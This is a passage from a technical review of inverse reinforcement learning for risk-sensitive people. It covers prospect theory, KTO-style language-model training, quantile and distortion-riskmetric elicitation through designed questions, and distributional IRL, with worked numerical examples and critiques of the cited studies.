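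Tian and colleagues generated 100 pairs of paths with random starting positions and levels of reasoning. From these, their inference algorithm estimated 25 reward values and a probability-weighting parameter for each player. It treated the level of reasoning as hidden and updated the probability of each level after every move. It did not infer the exponent of the value function, which was 0.7.

It identified the correct level in 86% of cases for one player and 92% for the other. The researchers compared the recovered rewards with those from a risk-neutral IRL method. The table shows how closely each set of rewards correlated with the true ones.

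| | Risk-neutral method | Method with prospect theory and levels |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, linear correlation | 0.615 | 0.865 |
| Player 2, linear correlation | 0.462 | 0.893 |
| Player 1, rank correlation | 0.529 | 0.824 |
| Player 2, rank correlation | 0.471 | 0.763 |

These are large improvements, but it is hard to say what caused them, because the risk-neutral method also left out levels of reasoning and analysed each player separately, as if that player already knew the other's path. A fairer test of prospect theory would have kept the levels and removed only the probability weighting. The demonstrations also came from the model that the better method assumed, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover its own assumptions, but not that people satisfy them.

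With real people, attitude to risk and depth of reasoning could also be hard to separate. A player who gives way may be a level-1 player who underestimates the chance that the other will yield, or a risk-neutral level-2 player who expects the other to push ahead. An observer needs to see many encounters to tell the two apart.

### Evidence from people

Kwon and colleagues did test people, and prospect theory predicted their choices better than Boltzmann rationality, both at the yellow light and when stacking cups with a robot. People who worked with the robot in the laboratory also felt that they finished more efficiently when it used the prospect-theory model, although most of their other ratings did not differ significantly.

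Both studies involved a single decision, and in the online cup-stacking study the researchers scored the models on the same choices they had used to fit them, which favours the model with more parameters. The researchers also simulated drivers who usually tried to beat a light that had a 95% chance of turning red, and prospect theory fitted these drivers too. If a model can fit both caution and recklessness in the same situation, fitting whichever one occurs is only weak evidence for the model.

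An experiment in the appendix is more convincing on this point. Seventeen people played two maze games in which they could see all the rewards but didn't know which of two versions of the maze they were in, one with a probability of 95% and the other 5%. The researchers fitted both models to each person's moves in one game and used them to predict their moves in the other. Prospect theory predicted these moves better overall, and the difference was statistically significant.

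The players were sometimes risk-seeking and sometimes cautious. Twelve of the 17 chose a 5% chance of 25 over a certain 2, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 on average. But 15 of the 17 chose a nearly certain 0.9 over a path that offered 1.6 with a 5% risk of losing 10, although the risky path was better on average. A Boltzmann-rational model can't predict a majority for the worse option in either case. Some of these choices may have been miscalculations, though, because it was very hard to work out the best path in the two minutes allowed per game.

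The model in this experiment also treats the next step and later ones inconsistently. It calculates the value of future squares by ordinary averaging, and applies prospect theory only to the step the person is about to take. Such a person plans as if they will stop weighing outcomes this way after the next move, and may then abandon the plan.

### Do parameters from single gambles carry over?

The 1992 medians would have worked for both of the maze choices above without any fitting. They give the 5% chance of 25 a value of 2.24, against 1.84 for the sure 2, and make the path with the possible loss of 10 clearly worse than the safe one. But they predicted the wrong choice for the cup towers. One reason may be that the participants there had learned the risk by watching five videos or building towers themselves, not from a list of probabilities, although two tasks are too few to tell.

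A more basic difficulty is that the same loss-aversion value means different things in different models. With a loss aversion of 2.25, again without curvature or probability weighting, standard prospect theory and the model based on surprises agree about whether to accept a coin toss that could win one amount or lose another. But they value a 25% chance of winning 100 differently. Under standard prospect theory with a reference point of 0, neither outcome is a loss, so the gamble is worth 25. Under the model based on surprises, not winning is a disappointment, so the gamble is worth only 12.9.

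If two coin tosses must both come up heads to win the 100, the gamble's value falls to 9.5 because the person can now be disappointed twice, even though the overall chance of winning is still 25%. An observer who measures someone's loss aversion on single gambles therefore can't predict their behaviour over many steps without also knowing when they learn the result of each step.

### Loss aversion or a terrible outcome?

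Someone may avoid a risk because they are loss-averse or because the bad outcome is very bad for them. The loss-averse commuter, who rides on 58% of working mornings, doesn't mind repairs any more than before. An observer who knows the rewards for riding and for taking the bus, but assumes the commuter is Boltzmann-rational and averages outcomes, would infer a reward of −7.5 for a repair day instead of 0. An assistant that relied on this figure would sacrifice up to 7.5 more reward than it should to spare the commuter a repair day.

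A change in the risk can correct this, but more of the same data can't, because both explanations predict exactly 58%. If the bicycle ages and breaks down after half of all rides, the loss-averse commuter rides on 25% of working mornings and the commuter who hates repairs on 11%. An observer who also has to estimate the curvature and the Boltzmann parameter would need further variations.

Ratliff and Mazumdar did not face this problem because they already knew the rewards, and Tian and colleagues did not because their rewards included no losses. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, estimated reward weights and prospect-theory parameters together, from simulated users who compared the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians. A method based on prospect theory chose better actions in new scenes than one based on expected utility when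 the users followed prospect theory, but the simpler expected-utility method did better when they maximised expected utility, presumably because the extra parameters needed more data. Tung and colleagues suggest that the simpler method had distorted the rewards to explain the caution of users who followed prospect theory. Their results fit this, but they measured the quality of the chosen actions, not the distortion.

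### Prospect theory as a training objective

The most widely tested use of a prospect-theory value function in AI infers nothing about anyone's attitude to risk. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used one to train language models on answers that carry only a label of good or bad. (KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization.) For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the "outcome" is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

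which measures how much more probable the answer is under the model in training than under a fixed reference model. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of this quantity over the trained model's own answers. The value is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{for a good answer},\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{for a bad answer},\end{cases}$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, β controls how sharply it bends, and training maximises the average value. The logistic function replaces the usual power curve because the power curve was numerically unstable here as well. Ethayarajh and colleagues left out probability weighting, on the grounds that people never see the full range of answers that a model could give.

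The method matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that needs pairs of answers, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, it raised the score on a school mathematics test from 40.0 to 53.5. Removing the function's reference point lowered the mathematics score by 4 points, and replacing its S-shaped curve with a straight line reduced the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 6.1.

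But the best settings differ from human loss aversion. By default, good and bad answers have the same weight. When the researchers gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, close to the human figure of 2.25, the score on the reasoning tasks fell to 30.5. They generally recommend giving good answers between one and one and a half times the total weight of bad ones, though they expect giving bad answers more weight to work better where avoiding harm matters most, as with toxic language. The researchers tried several values and kept what worked on benchmarks, so the values don't measure how the people who labelled the answers feel about losses.

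Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that two reward functions can predict the same preferences between answers and lead to the same best policy, yet imply different prospect-theory values, so comparisons between answers cannot determine those values. Suppose two answers to a prompt have rewards of 1 and 0. Adding 3 to both leaves the difference at 1, so the predicted preference stays the same. With β = 1 and a reference point fixed at 0, however, their values change from 0.73 and 0.50 to 0.98 and 0.95, because a gain and a neutral outcome have become two large gains.

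In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added the missing probability weighting. They assumed that it has the same shape as for gambles over money, because there are too many possible outputs to infer it. Their method ignores some words of an answer during training, in a pattern based on this shape. Training on fresh answers from the model usually works better than training on a fixed collection, and in their instruction-following tests it gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high. Their method closed this gap using the fixed collection, if the data were good enough.

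Liu and colleagues see this as support for an explanation based on human perception. But their method also worked on maths problems whose answers a program can check, where it needed new training data up to 64 times less often with no loss in performance. Checking those answers involves no human perception of probability, so the benefit there must have another source, such as more stable training. Others value KTO for practical reasons. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual, describes it as robust when good and bad labels are unevenly distributed, and *SLIME* (2026) points out that it doesn't need paired answers.

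## Questions put to investors: inferring quantile and distortion preferences

Prospect theory gives every outcome of a gamble some weight, whereas a quantile maximiser considers only one point of the distribution. The driver on the mountain pass had to make only one such choice, but when a task has many steps, a quantile maximiser's behaviour can badly mislead an observer.

### A seller with ten days

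*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) uses the example of someone who has ten days to sell an asset. The first offer is 5. On each later day the seller gets a new offer, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 24, and either accepts it or loses it and waits for the next.

Suppose the seller wants the 10% quantile of the sale price to be as high as possible. After the first offer, nine remain. Each has a 76% chance of being below 19, so a seller who holds out for at least 19 fails with probability 0.76⁹ = 8.5%. This is less than 10%, so the 10% quantile of the price is 19. Holding out for 20 would fail 13.4% of the time, which is too often. The same calculation gives 23 for a seller who maximises the median and 24 for one who maximises the 90% quantile.

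Suppose it is the ninth day and the offer is 14. The last offer, taken alone, has a 10% quantile of only 2, so a seller who applied the rule afresh would accept any offer above 2, including 14. But if the original plan included accepting any ninth-day offer above 2, the chance of a price below 19 would rise from 8.5% to 10.7%, and the plan's 10% quantile would fall below 19. Gilbert and Weng call this a failure of dynamic consistency, meaning that the later part of an optimal plan may not be optimal by itself. The usual recursion finds the best last step first and works backwards, so it requires the later part to be optimal by itself.

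Gilbert and Weng list three responses from decision theory. A person can choose afresh at every step, stick to the original plan, or compromise between the two. Their algorithm assumes the agent sticks to the plan. An observer would have to find out which response a demonstrator follows, as well as which quantile they care about.

Sticking to the plan can require remembering what has happened so far. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024) explain in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* that the best action may depend on the whole history, and that a recursion works again if it tracks a risk level along with the state. By the ninth day, the seller has had eight new offers in a row below 19, which happens 11.1% of the time. A plan that is allowed to fail in 10% of all cases can fail in 90% of these, so the seller can now judge the future by its 90% quantile. That quantile is 22 for the last offer, so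 the seller rejects the 14.

An observer who saw only this refusal would conclude that the seller maximises a quantile above 60%, because the last offer has a 60% chance of being 14 or less. The seller actually maximises the 10% quantile. Someone like this seller, who is cautious about the sale as a whole, can therefore look reckless after a run of bad luck.

### Learning to maximise a quantile

Gilbert and Weng found a way to use ordinary reinforcement learning for this problem. If the seller knew that the best attainable quantile was 19, they could replace the price with a reward of 1 for any sale at 19 or above and 0 for any other result. Maximising the average of this reward means maximising the chance of reaching 19. Since the agent doesn't know the right threshold, the algorithm starts with a guess. It raises the threshold when the agent can reach it with a probability of at least 1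 − τ, and otherwise lowers it. It improves the policy at the same time, but changes the threshold more slowly so that the policy has time to adjust. In a test based on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, with τ at 30%, the threshold settled at a prize level that the contestant could reach about 70% of the time. Jiang, Hu and Peng (2022), in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, also run two updates at different speeds, but train a neural network as the policy.

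When the agent has to estimate the probabilities from experience, a small error can also change a plan's quantile sharply. If a plan yields 0 with a probability of 9% and 24 otherwise, its 10% quantile is 24, but if the probability of 0 is 11%, the quantile is 0. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues therefore average the quantiles in a short interval just below the target. With an interval from 5% to 10%, the plan's value falls gradually as the probability of 0 rises, from 24 at 5% to 4.8 at 9%. The interval shrinks as the agent learns more.

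In their experiment, the best learned policies accepted first-day offers from 24 upwards for the 90% quantile, from 22 for the median and from 14 for the 10% quantile. The exact answers are 24, 23 and 19, so only the 10% threshold was far too low. The exact planning method has to keep every distribution of returns that the seller could still achieve, which is too many to store, so the researchers used a simpler planner. It picks each action by that action's own 10% quantile, which repeats the excessive caution of the ninth day at every step.

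They also prove that exact evaluation is PP-hard, even for a fixed policy in a process with two states and one action. It is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for most assignments of true or false to its variables, a problem for which nobody expects an efficient general method. People presumably don't solve it exactly, so an IRL method that assumed perfect quantile planning would probably misread them in long tasks, just as the simple planner's threshold of 14 would mislead an observer who assumed it was optimal.

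### Weighting the quantiles

A single quantile is the simplest member of a large family of decision rules. For an uncertain loss $X$ with quantiles $Q_\tau(X)$, a distortion riskmetric is

$$\rho_h(X) = \int_0^1 Q_{1-u}(X)\,dh(u),$$

where the distortion function $h$ starts at $h(0) = 0$. The value $h(u)$ is the total weight that a person puts on the worst share $u$ of outcomes. If $h(u) = u$, every outcome counts in proportion to its probability, and the result is the mean. If $h$ rises in a straight line to 1 at $u = 0.1$ and then stays there, all the weight is on the worst 10%, which gives CVaR. If $h$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $u = 0.1$, the result is the 90% quantile of the loss. The function may also come down again. If it jumps to 1 at 0.1 and back to 0 at 0.9, the result is the 90% quantile minus the 10% quantile, a measure of spread.

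When $h$ never decreases and ends at 1, this is the same idea as Yaari's dual theory from the discussion of Allais.

*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) gives an example of a question that could reveal an investor's distortion function. The investor chooses between two portfolios with the following loss quantiles, where negative numbers are gains.

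| Quantile | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | −12 |
| 10% | −5 | −11 |
| 20% | −3.7 | −6 |
| 30% | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| 40% | −1 | −0.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 3 | 4 |
| 70% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 7 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 13 | 10 |

If the losses between these points lie on straight lines, four distortion functions rank the portfolios as follows.

| What the investor minimises | A | B | Choice |
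|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.33 | 1.13 | B |
| Average of the worst 10% | 11 | 9.75 | B |
| 90% quantile | 9 | 9.5 | A |
| Gap between the 10% and 90% quantiles | 14 | 20.5 | A |

An investor who never makes mistakes and picks A must be using one of the last two rules. To find out which, the observer could add a fixed fee of 5 to portfolio A and ask again. The fee raises A's 90% quantile to 14, so an investor who minimises this quantile switches to B. It leaves the gap at 14, so an investor who minimises the gap stays with A. A fee of 0.2 would not separate the two rules, because both investors would still choose A.

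### Choosing the question that separates the candidates

Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, turned this into a general method. The observer starts with a finite list of candidates, each pairing a cost function with a risk measure. The risk measures are weighted mixtures of CVaRs at different levels, which excludes single quantiles and measures of spread. The observer sets the outcome probabilities for each action, sees which action the person chooses, and then designs the next situation.

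Cheng and colleagues prove that for any two different candidates, there is some situation in which they lead to different choices. Among other conditions, the proof requires at least three outcomes with different costs. With only two outcomes, everyone picks the action with the smaller chance of the worse outcome, whatever their attitude to risk.

Suppose the possible losses are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the observer wants to know whether a person minimises the average loss over the worst 20% of outcomes or over the worst half. The observer can offer the person a choice between a 50% chance of losing 0.5 and a 20% chance of losing 1.

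| | 50% chance of losing 0.5 | 20% chance of losing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst 20% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average of the worst half | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The answer shows which of the two candidates the person uses. If the first option had only a 30% chance of losing 0.5, its average over the worst half would be 0.3, and a person using either candidate would choose it.

The method compares questions using regret, the extra risk of choosing the wrong option according to a candidate. Here the second option has a regret of 0.5 for someone who uses the worst 20%, and the first has a regret of 0.1 for someone who uses the worst half. The question's distinguishing power is the product of the two, 0.05. The product is high only when both regrets are large. Lowering the 20% chance of losing 1 to 17.5% raises the product to 0.056, because the second option becomes more clearly attractive to someone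 who uses the worst half.

After each answer, the observer gives every candidate a weight proportional to

$$\exp(-k \times \text{total regret of the person's choices so far}).$$

If $k = 4$ and the person picks the second option in the table, the weight of the worst-20% candidate is multiplied by $e^{-2}$, so it falls by a factor of about 7. The weight of the other candidate doesn't change. One version of the method then chooses the question that best separates the two leading candidates. Another chooses the question that best separates pairs of candidates on average, with the pairs drawn according to their weights. This helps early on, when the true candidate may not be among the leaders.

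In simulations with 36 candidates and a pool of 500 situations, all versions of the method found the right candidate, but random questions needed up to 5,000 rounds. Both ways of designing questions were much faster, which matters because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, a client of an automated investment adviser won't answer hundreds of questions. A larger $k$ speeds up learning further, but makes the method more likely to settle on a wrong candidate.

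They also show that one question is enough when the losses are known amounts of money and the person can choose among as many suitable options as there are candidates, because a different option is then best under each candidate. But the proof assumes that the person makes no mistakes, and someone comparing 36 distributions of losses at once is likely to make some.

The method extends to tasks with no fixed end, where the observer must also infer how much the person discounts later costs. The simulated person applies the risk measure afresh at each step, as in the driving study's nested evaluation, so their plans and actions don't conflict as the seller's did. Although the observer sees a complete policy in each round, it learns more slowly than from single choices.

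Cheng and colleagues also tested a case where the true risk level, 0.24, was not among the candidates, which ran from 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.04. With designed questions, the method eventually settled on what the researchers call the closest candidate, while random questions left it undecided. They count this in favour of designed questions. But 0.24 is exactly halfway between the candidates 0.22 and 0.26, so indecision seems the more accurate result.

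### Investors who answer inconsistently

Liu, Liu and Wei allow for mistakes and cover a wider range of distortion functions, including single quantiles and measures of spread. Their experiments use 19 candidates, among them the 70%, 80% and 90% quantiles of loss, CVaRs at the same levels and the range from best to worst.

They prove that some question separates any two distortion functions unless one is a non-negative multiple of the other. Two functions that are positive multiples of each other rank everything the same way, so nobody needs to separate them. The proof uses the fact that a distortion riskmetric is linear in the quantiles of the loss:

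1. Look for a curve $r(t)$, defined for every quantile level $t$, that has negative risk under one distortion function and positive risk under the other. If no such curve existed, every curve with zero risk under the second function would also have zero risk under the first, and the two functions would be multiples of each other after all.
2. This curve may fall in places, which the quantiles of a real loss cannot do. So add a straight line $Mt$ that is steep enough for the sum to rise everywhere.
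3. Offer a choice between a loss with quantiles $Mt + r(t)$ and one with quantiles $Mt$. The difference in risk between them is just the risk of $r$, so a person with the first distortion function prefers the first loss and a person with the second function prefers the second.

The candidates start out equally likely. After each answer, the probability of every candidate is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa}} \quad\text{if it predicted the answer, and}\quad \frac{1}{1+e^{\kappa}} \quad\text{if it did not,}$$

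and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In the experiments κ is 0.2, so the two factors are 0.55 and 0.45. The update ignores how strongly a candidate favours one option. This gives up some information, but the observer doesn't need to know how the chance of a mistake depends on the stakes. The person only has to choose the option they prefer more than half of the time.

This makes it easy to estimate how many answers the method needs. An answer that separates two candidates changes the odds between them by a factor of 1.22, so the true candidate reaches odds of 99 to 1 over a single rival once it has correctly predicted 23 more answers than the rival. This takes an average of about 29 separating questions if the investor answers according to their preference 90% of the time, and about 115 if they do so 60% of the time.

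The simulations fit this estimate. Liu, Liu and Wei built questions from the historical returns of 100 companies in the S&P 500 index. When the simulated investor followed its preference only 60% of the time, the algorithm roughly identified it after about 100 questions. At 90% it was faster and fluctuated less. At 60%, even if all 100 questions distinguish the true preference from one particular rival, there is about a 2% chance that most of the answers favour the rival, and there are 18 rivals.

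The researchers also prove that, if the true preference is on the list, the total probability of the wrong candidates after $m$ questions is, with high confidence, at most of the order of

$$\exp\left(-cm + O\!\left(\sqrt{m \log m}\right)\right).$$

Since $m$ eventually grows much faster than $\sqrt{m \log m}$, this is close to exponential convergence, but the constant $c$ is tiny. The algorithm usually bases its question on the two leading candidates. In 1% of rounds it uses a random pair instead, and the proof counts only the random rounds that pair the true candidate with a given rival. With 19 candidates and an investor who is right 60% of the time, $c$ is about 0.0000023, and the full bound gives no guarantee at 95% confidence until after almost four trillion questions. Only the simulations provide evidence that 100 questions may be enough.

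### When the true preference is not on the list

In four simulations, Liu, Liu and Wei gave the investor a distortion function that was not among the candidates. Each time, the probability assigned to a similar candidate rose to nearly 100%. For example, an investor who minimised the average of the worst 5% of losses looked like one who minimised the average of the worst 10%. The researchers see this as evidence of robustness.

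The error can still be large for rare, severe losses. For a 5% chance of losing 100, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 100, but in the worst 10% it is 50. An adviser who trusted the result would judge this risk to be half as bad as the client does, and would be almost certain of being right. The method's tolerance of mistakes makes the problem harder to notice, because it treats every answer that contradicts the leading candidate as noise. Repeating some questions would be one check, since a person who gives the same unexpected answer each time is probably not making a mistake.

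The 19 candidates also don't include the mean. An investor who minimised the average loss would therefore appear to have a special attitude to risk, whichever candidate was selected. This is the reverse of the usual error in IRL, where the observer assumes that the demonstrator maximises expected value.

### Known amounts and unknown rewards

Liu, Liu and Wei infer an investor's attitude to risk when the observer already knows the amounts of money involved. They do not infer how much the investor values anything else, and they assume that each unit of loss is equally bad, so a curved utility function would distort the result. Cheng and colleagues also infer the cost function, but in their experiments the observer already knows that the three outcomes have costs of 0, 0.5 and 1, and at most has to work out which cost belongs to which outcome.

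Inferring an unknown reward function together with a quantile is much harder, partly because single choices by a quantile maximiser reveal only the order of the outcomes. When rewards add up over time, choices also depend on the distances between rewards, but the effect of these distances is easy to confuse with that of the quantile. For example, a seller in the ten-day example might accept 14 on the first day but not 13. If the seller does not mind waiting, this threshold implies a quantile between about 0.5% and 1%, which is extremely cautious. But if each day of waiting is as bad as losing 1 from the price, a seller who maximises the 10% quantile has the same threshold.

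The observer could settle this with a question that involves no risk, such as whether the seller would prefer a guaranteed 14 today or a guaranteed 14.5 tomorrow. A seller who dislikes waiting would take the 14, and one who doesn't mind waiting would take the 14.5. More generally, an observer could first infer the rewards from choices between guaranteed sequences of events, then vary the probabilities to infer the quantile, and then check whether the person sticks to a plan. No IRL method in the literature appears to do this for an unrestricted reward function.

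Economists have come closest to inferring rewards from people with quantile preferences. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (Liu, de Castro and Galvao, 2026) uses US data on consumption and investment to estimate a quantile and the parameters of a utility function together. In its model, a consumer in every period maximises current utility plus the discounted τ-quantile of future value. If the consumer has invested the best amount in an asset, the τ-quantile of the net benefit from investing slightly more is zero. With only one asset, a lower quantile and more patience could explain the same behaviour. A second asset adds a condition that the same quantile and utility function must satisfy, so the method requires at least two such investment choices.

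They estimate that consumers are slightly averse to risk, and slightly less willing to shift consumption between periods than logarithmic utility implies. But they assume the form of the utility function and apply it to a quantity they can measure, so they could not use the method to learn how much a commuter dislikes repairing a bicycle.

### Designed questions and passive demonstrations

An observer who only watches may never see an informative choice. If one investment fund has smaller losses than another at every quantile, every investor whose distortion function never decreases prefers it, so the choice doesn't show which of these functions an investor uses. The economists' method works with passive data because people already divide their money among several assets, but it needs strong assumptions about the utility function. Designed questions also state the probabilities, so the observer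 doesn't have to separate an attitude to risk from a mistaken belief, as they would with the driver who kept far behind the leading car.

Questions also have disadvantages. One that separates two candidates well may be useless for detecting a third that nobody listed. Nobody has tested either questioning method on people, who may answer questions about imaginary losses differently from how they would act with their own money. In the Dutch experiment, for example, fewer people gave the Allais answers when the prizes were small and real. Passive demonstrations have real consequences for the demonstrator, and when there are many of them, an observer can use the whole distribution of returns instead of a list of separate choices, as *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes.

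## Matching the whole distribution of returns

Most methods that learn from demonstrations compare policies by their average returns, which can hide large differences. The following example has the same structure as one in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025). A market trader has an equal chance of a good morning, with a reward of 1, or a bad morning, with a reward of 0. In the afternoon, the trader can work for a reward of 1 or rest for a reward of 0. A steady trader works only after a bad morning, and so ends every day with 1. A second trader tosses a coin to decide whether to work. This trader also averages 1, but ends the day with 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.

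Both traders have an average return of 1. They have good mornings equally often, and both work on half of all afternoons. Under any reward function for states and actions, average return depends only on how often each state and action occurs, so the two traders' averages are always equal. A method that matches only averages therefore can't distinguish them.

### Stochastic dominance

One way to compare whole distributions is first-order stochastic dominance. A random return $X$ dominates $Y$ if

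$$P(X \le z) \le P(Y \le z) \quad\text{for every } z.$$

This means that $X$ is at least as high as $Y$ at every quantile, so everyone who prefers more to less finds $X$ at least as good, whatever the shape of their utility function. A third trader, who works every afternoon, ends the day with 1 or 2 with equal probability, and this distribution dominates those of the other two. Neither of the first two dominates the other, because the coin-tosser does worse than the steady trader in the worst quarter of cases and better in the best quarter.

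The size of a violation measures how far a demonstrator's return $Z^E$ is from dominating the return $Z^\pi$ of some other policy:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_v(Z^\pi) - Q_v(Z^E),\, 0\big)\,dv.$$

If the steady trader is the demonstrator, the coin-tosser's return is higher by 1 in the best quarter of cases. The violation is therefore 0.25, even though the two have the same average return.

### Learning a reward that is itself random

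In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Feiyang Wu, Ye Zhao and Anqi Wu use this measure to infer rewards. They treat rewards as random, so the same action in the same state can give a different reward each time. A neural network gives every action a reward distribution with its own average, spread and, in some versions, skew. Ordinary IRL looks for rewards that give the demonstrator at least as high an average return as other policies. This method instead looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's returns dominate those of the policy it is training.

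Each round of training has six steps:

1. Take a batch of states and actions from the demonstrations.
2. In each of these states, draw another action from the current policy. Then draw a random reward for both actions from the current reward distributions.
3. Add up the discounted rewards to get sample returns for the demonstrator and for the policy. Sorting the samples gives estimates of the quantiles.
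4. Update a second network, the critic, which describes the return after each action by 200 quantiles.
5. Update the policy so that it favours actions with a higher distortion risk measure, which is a weighted average of those quantiles.
6. Update the reward distributions to reduce the violation of dominance, with a penalty for moving away from a prior distribution.

Ideally, step 5 would use the same violation as step 6, and the policy would try to beat the demonstrator at the quantiles where it is already ahead. The researchers found this intractable and substituted a fixed risk measure, by default the average of the worst 5% of returns. They chose this measure in advance, so the method doesn't infer the demonstrator's attitude to risk. The substitution also weakens the guarantee. If one return distribution dominates another, every distortion risk measure ranks it at least as high, but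 a higher rank on a single measure doesn't imply dominance.

The observer never sees any rewards, so the demonstrator's returns in step 3 also come from the current guess. This gives step 6 a trivial solution. If every action has the prior as its reward distribution, all policies have the same distribution of returns, so there is no violation and no penalty. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, where rewards of zero explain any behaviour. Something outside the formula, perhaps sampling noise or the order of the updates, presumably keeps training away from this solution. The revised version of the paper proves that training approaches a point where the reward update stops changing, but this doesn't rule out the trivial solution.

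### A grid, some mice and simulated robots

The first experiment used a five-by-five grid with two goals. One goal gave a reliable reward, and the other a normally distributed reward with a mean and variance of 1. A risk-averse agent went to the reliable goal in nine of its ten demonstrations. The method located both goals and attributed a high variance to the uncertain one. Bayesian IRL, which learns a reward distribution by matching averages, found roughly the right averages but missed the variance and assigned high rewards to a corner that had none.

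The second experiment used recordings of mice exploring an arena without explicit reward. The researchers divided the behaviour into ten "syllables", such as grooming and sniffing, and treated the choice of the next syllable as the action. From 159 sequences, they inferred a reward distribution for each transition and compared it with dopamine levels recorded in the animals' brains. The version with skewed distributions matched best. Its average rewards correlated with average dopamine levels at about 0.3, and the shapes of its distributions were closer to those of the dopamine levels than Bayesian IRL's were.

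The inference did not use the dopamine readings, so this correlation is the best evidence that the recovered rewards correspond to something real. But at 0.3, it accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and dopamine is at best an indirect measure of what a mouse wants.

In the third experiment, simulated robots risked a large random penalty for unsafe movements. HalfCheetah, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at every step above a certain speed. The researchers trained risk-averse demonstrators and gave each method ten demonstrations. The table shows the average returns for two of the robots.

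| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional IRL | 3,469 | 886 |
| Behaviour cloning, which copies actions directly | 2,828 | 346 |
| ValueDICE, which relies on average returns | 1,259 | 260 |
| Offline ML-IRL, which also learns a model of the environment | 826 | 192 |
| Demonstrator | 3,540 | 892 |

The comparison favours the new method because the demonstrators had learned to maximise CVaR, the same risk measure the method used, whereas ValueDICE and Offline ML-IRL assumed risk-neutral demonstrators. Offline ML-IRL's environment model also came from data collected under risk-neutral rewards. Comparing variants of the new method is more informative. Their scores were scaled from 0 for the worst variant to 1 for the best. On HalfCheetah, replacing dominance with matching averages reduced the score from 1 to 0.22, even when the method kept random rewards and the quantile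 critic.

The choice of risk measure mattered just as much. In one of the revised version's tests, the score on HalfCheetah was 3,540 with the average of the worst 5%, 2,851 with the average of the worst 90%, and 445 with a strongly risk-seeking measure. An observer who doesn't know the demonstrator's attitude to risk therefore can't rely on the results in the table.

When the rewards were not random, the method beat the others on Hopper and on a third robot, Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it scored 7,779, against 11,231 for Offline ML-IRL, which had additional data. When the method had the same amount of data as Offline ML-IRL, it scored 11,239.

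### Is the reward random, or is the demonstrator cautious?

The variance recovered on the grid is hard to interpret. Suppose the reliable goal is worth 1, and three travellers differ in the reward they get at the other goal and in how they judge it.

| Average reward | Standard deviation | How the traveller judges it | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | average of the worst half | 0.20 |
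| 1 | 0.39 | average of the worst 5% | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0 | ordinary average | 0.20 |

With the same Boltzmann noise, all three travellers go to the reliable goal equally often, so even ten thousand demonstrations would not distinguish them. If the method assumes that the first traveller judges a goal by its worst 5% of returns, it can at best recover a standard deviation of 0.39, although the true one is 1.

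Knowing the risk measure isn't enough either. If a traveller is known to use the worst 5%, these choices show only that the average minus 2.06 standard deviations equals 0.20. This fits a guaranteed reward of 0.20 as well as many random ones, so an observer needs a prior to choose between them. Of the normal distributions that fit, the closest to a standard normal prior has an average of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.40. An observer who relied on this prior would infer that the reward was random even if it were fixed.

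The method's derivation adds to the confusion by using the same distribution for both the reward's true randomness and the observer's belief about the reward. More data should narrow the belief but not the randomness. The revised paper does not claim that the recovered distribution is the only possible one, and it leaves learning the risk measure to future work.

Further choices could separate the three travellers. Suppose they can either commit to 100 visits to the uncertain goal or take a certain 50. Variations in independent rewards partly cancel out over many visits, so the first two travellers value the visits at about 92, while the third values them at 20 and takes the 50. To distinguish the first two, the observer could offer a 90% chance of 1 against a certain 0.5. The gamble's worst half of outcomes averages 0.8, but its worst 5% averages 0, so only the first traveller accepts. None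 of these choices occur on a grid where the demonstrator just walks to a goal.

### Copying the distribution of returns

An observer who already knows the rewards and only wants to imitate the demonstrator doesn't need to know the demonstrator's attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli look for a policy whose return distribution is as close as possible to the demonstrator's in Wasserstein distance, the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. For the two traders, this distance is 0.5. If the distance is at most ε, the average returns differ by at most ε, and the averages of the worst fraction α of returns differ by at most ε/α. A close copy is therefore about as cautious as the demonstrator, whichever risk measure the demonstrator uses.

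The copy needs to remember earlier rewards, though. If the afternoon state doesn't record how the morning went, every policy that looks only at the current state has a distance of at least 0.5 from the steady trader. Lazzati and Metelli prove that some policy that depends only on the state, the time step and the total reward so far has exactly the demonstrator's return distribution. They round the rewards to limit the number of possible totals, which adds an error of at most the rounding step times the number of time steps.

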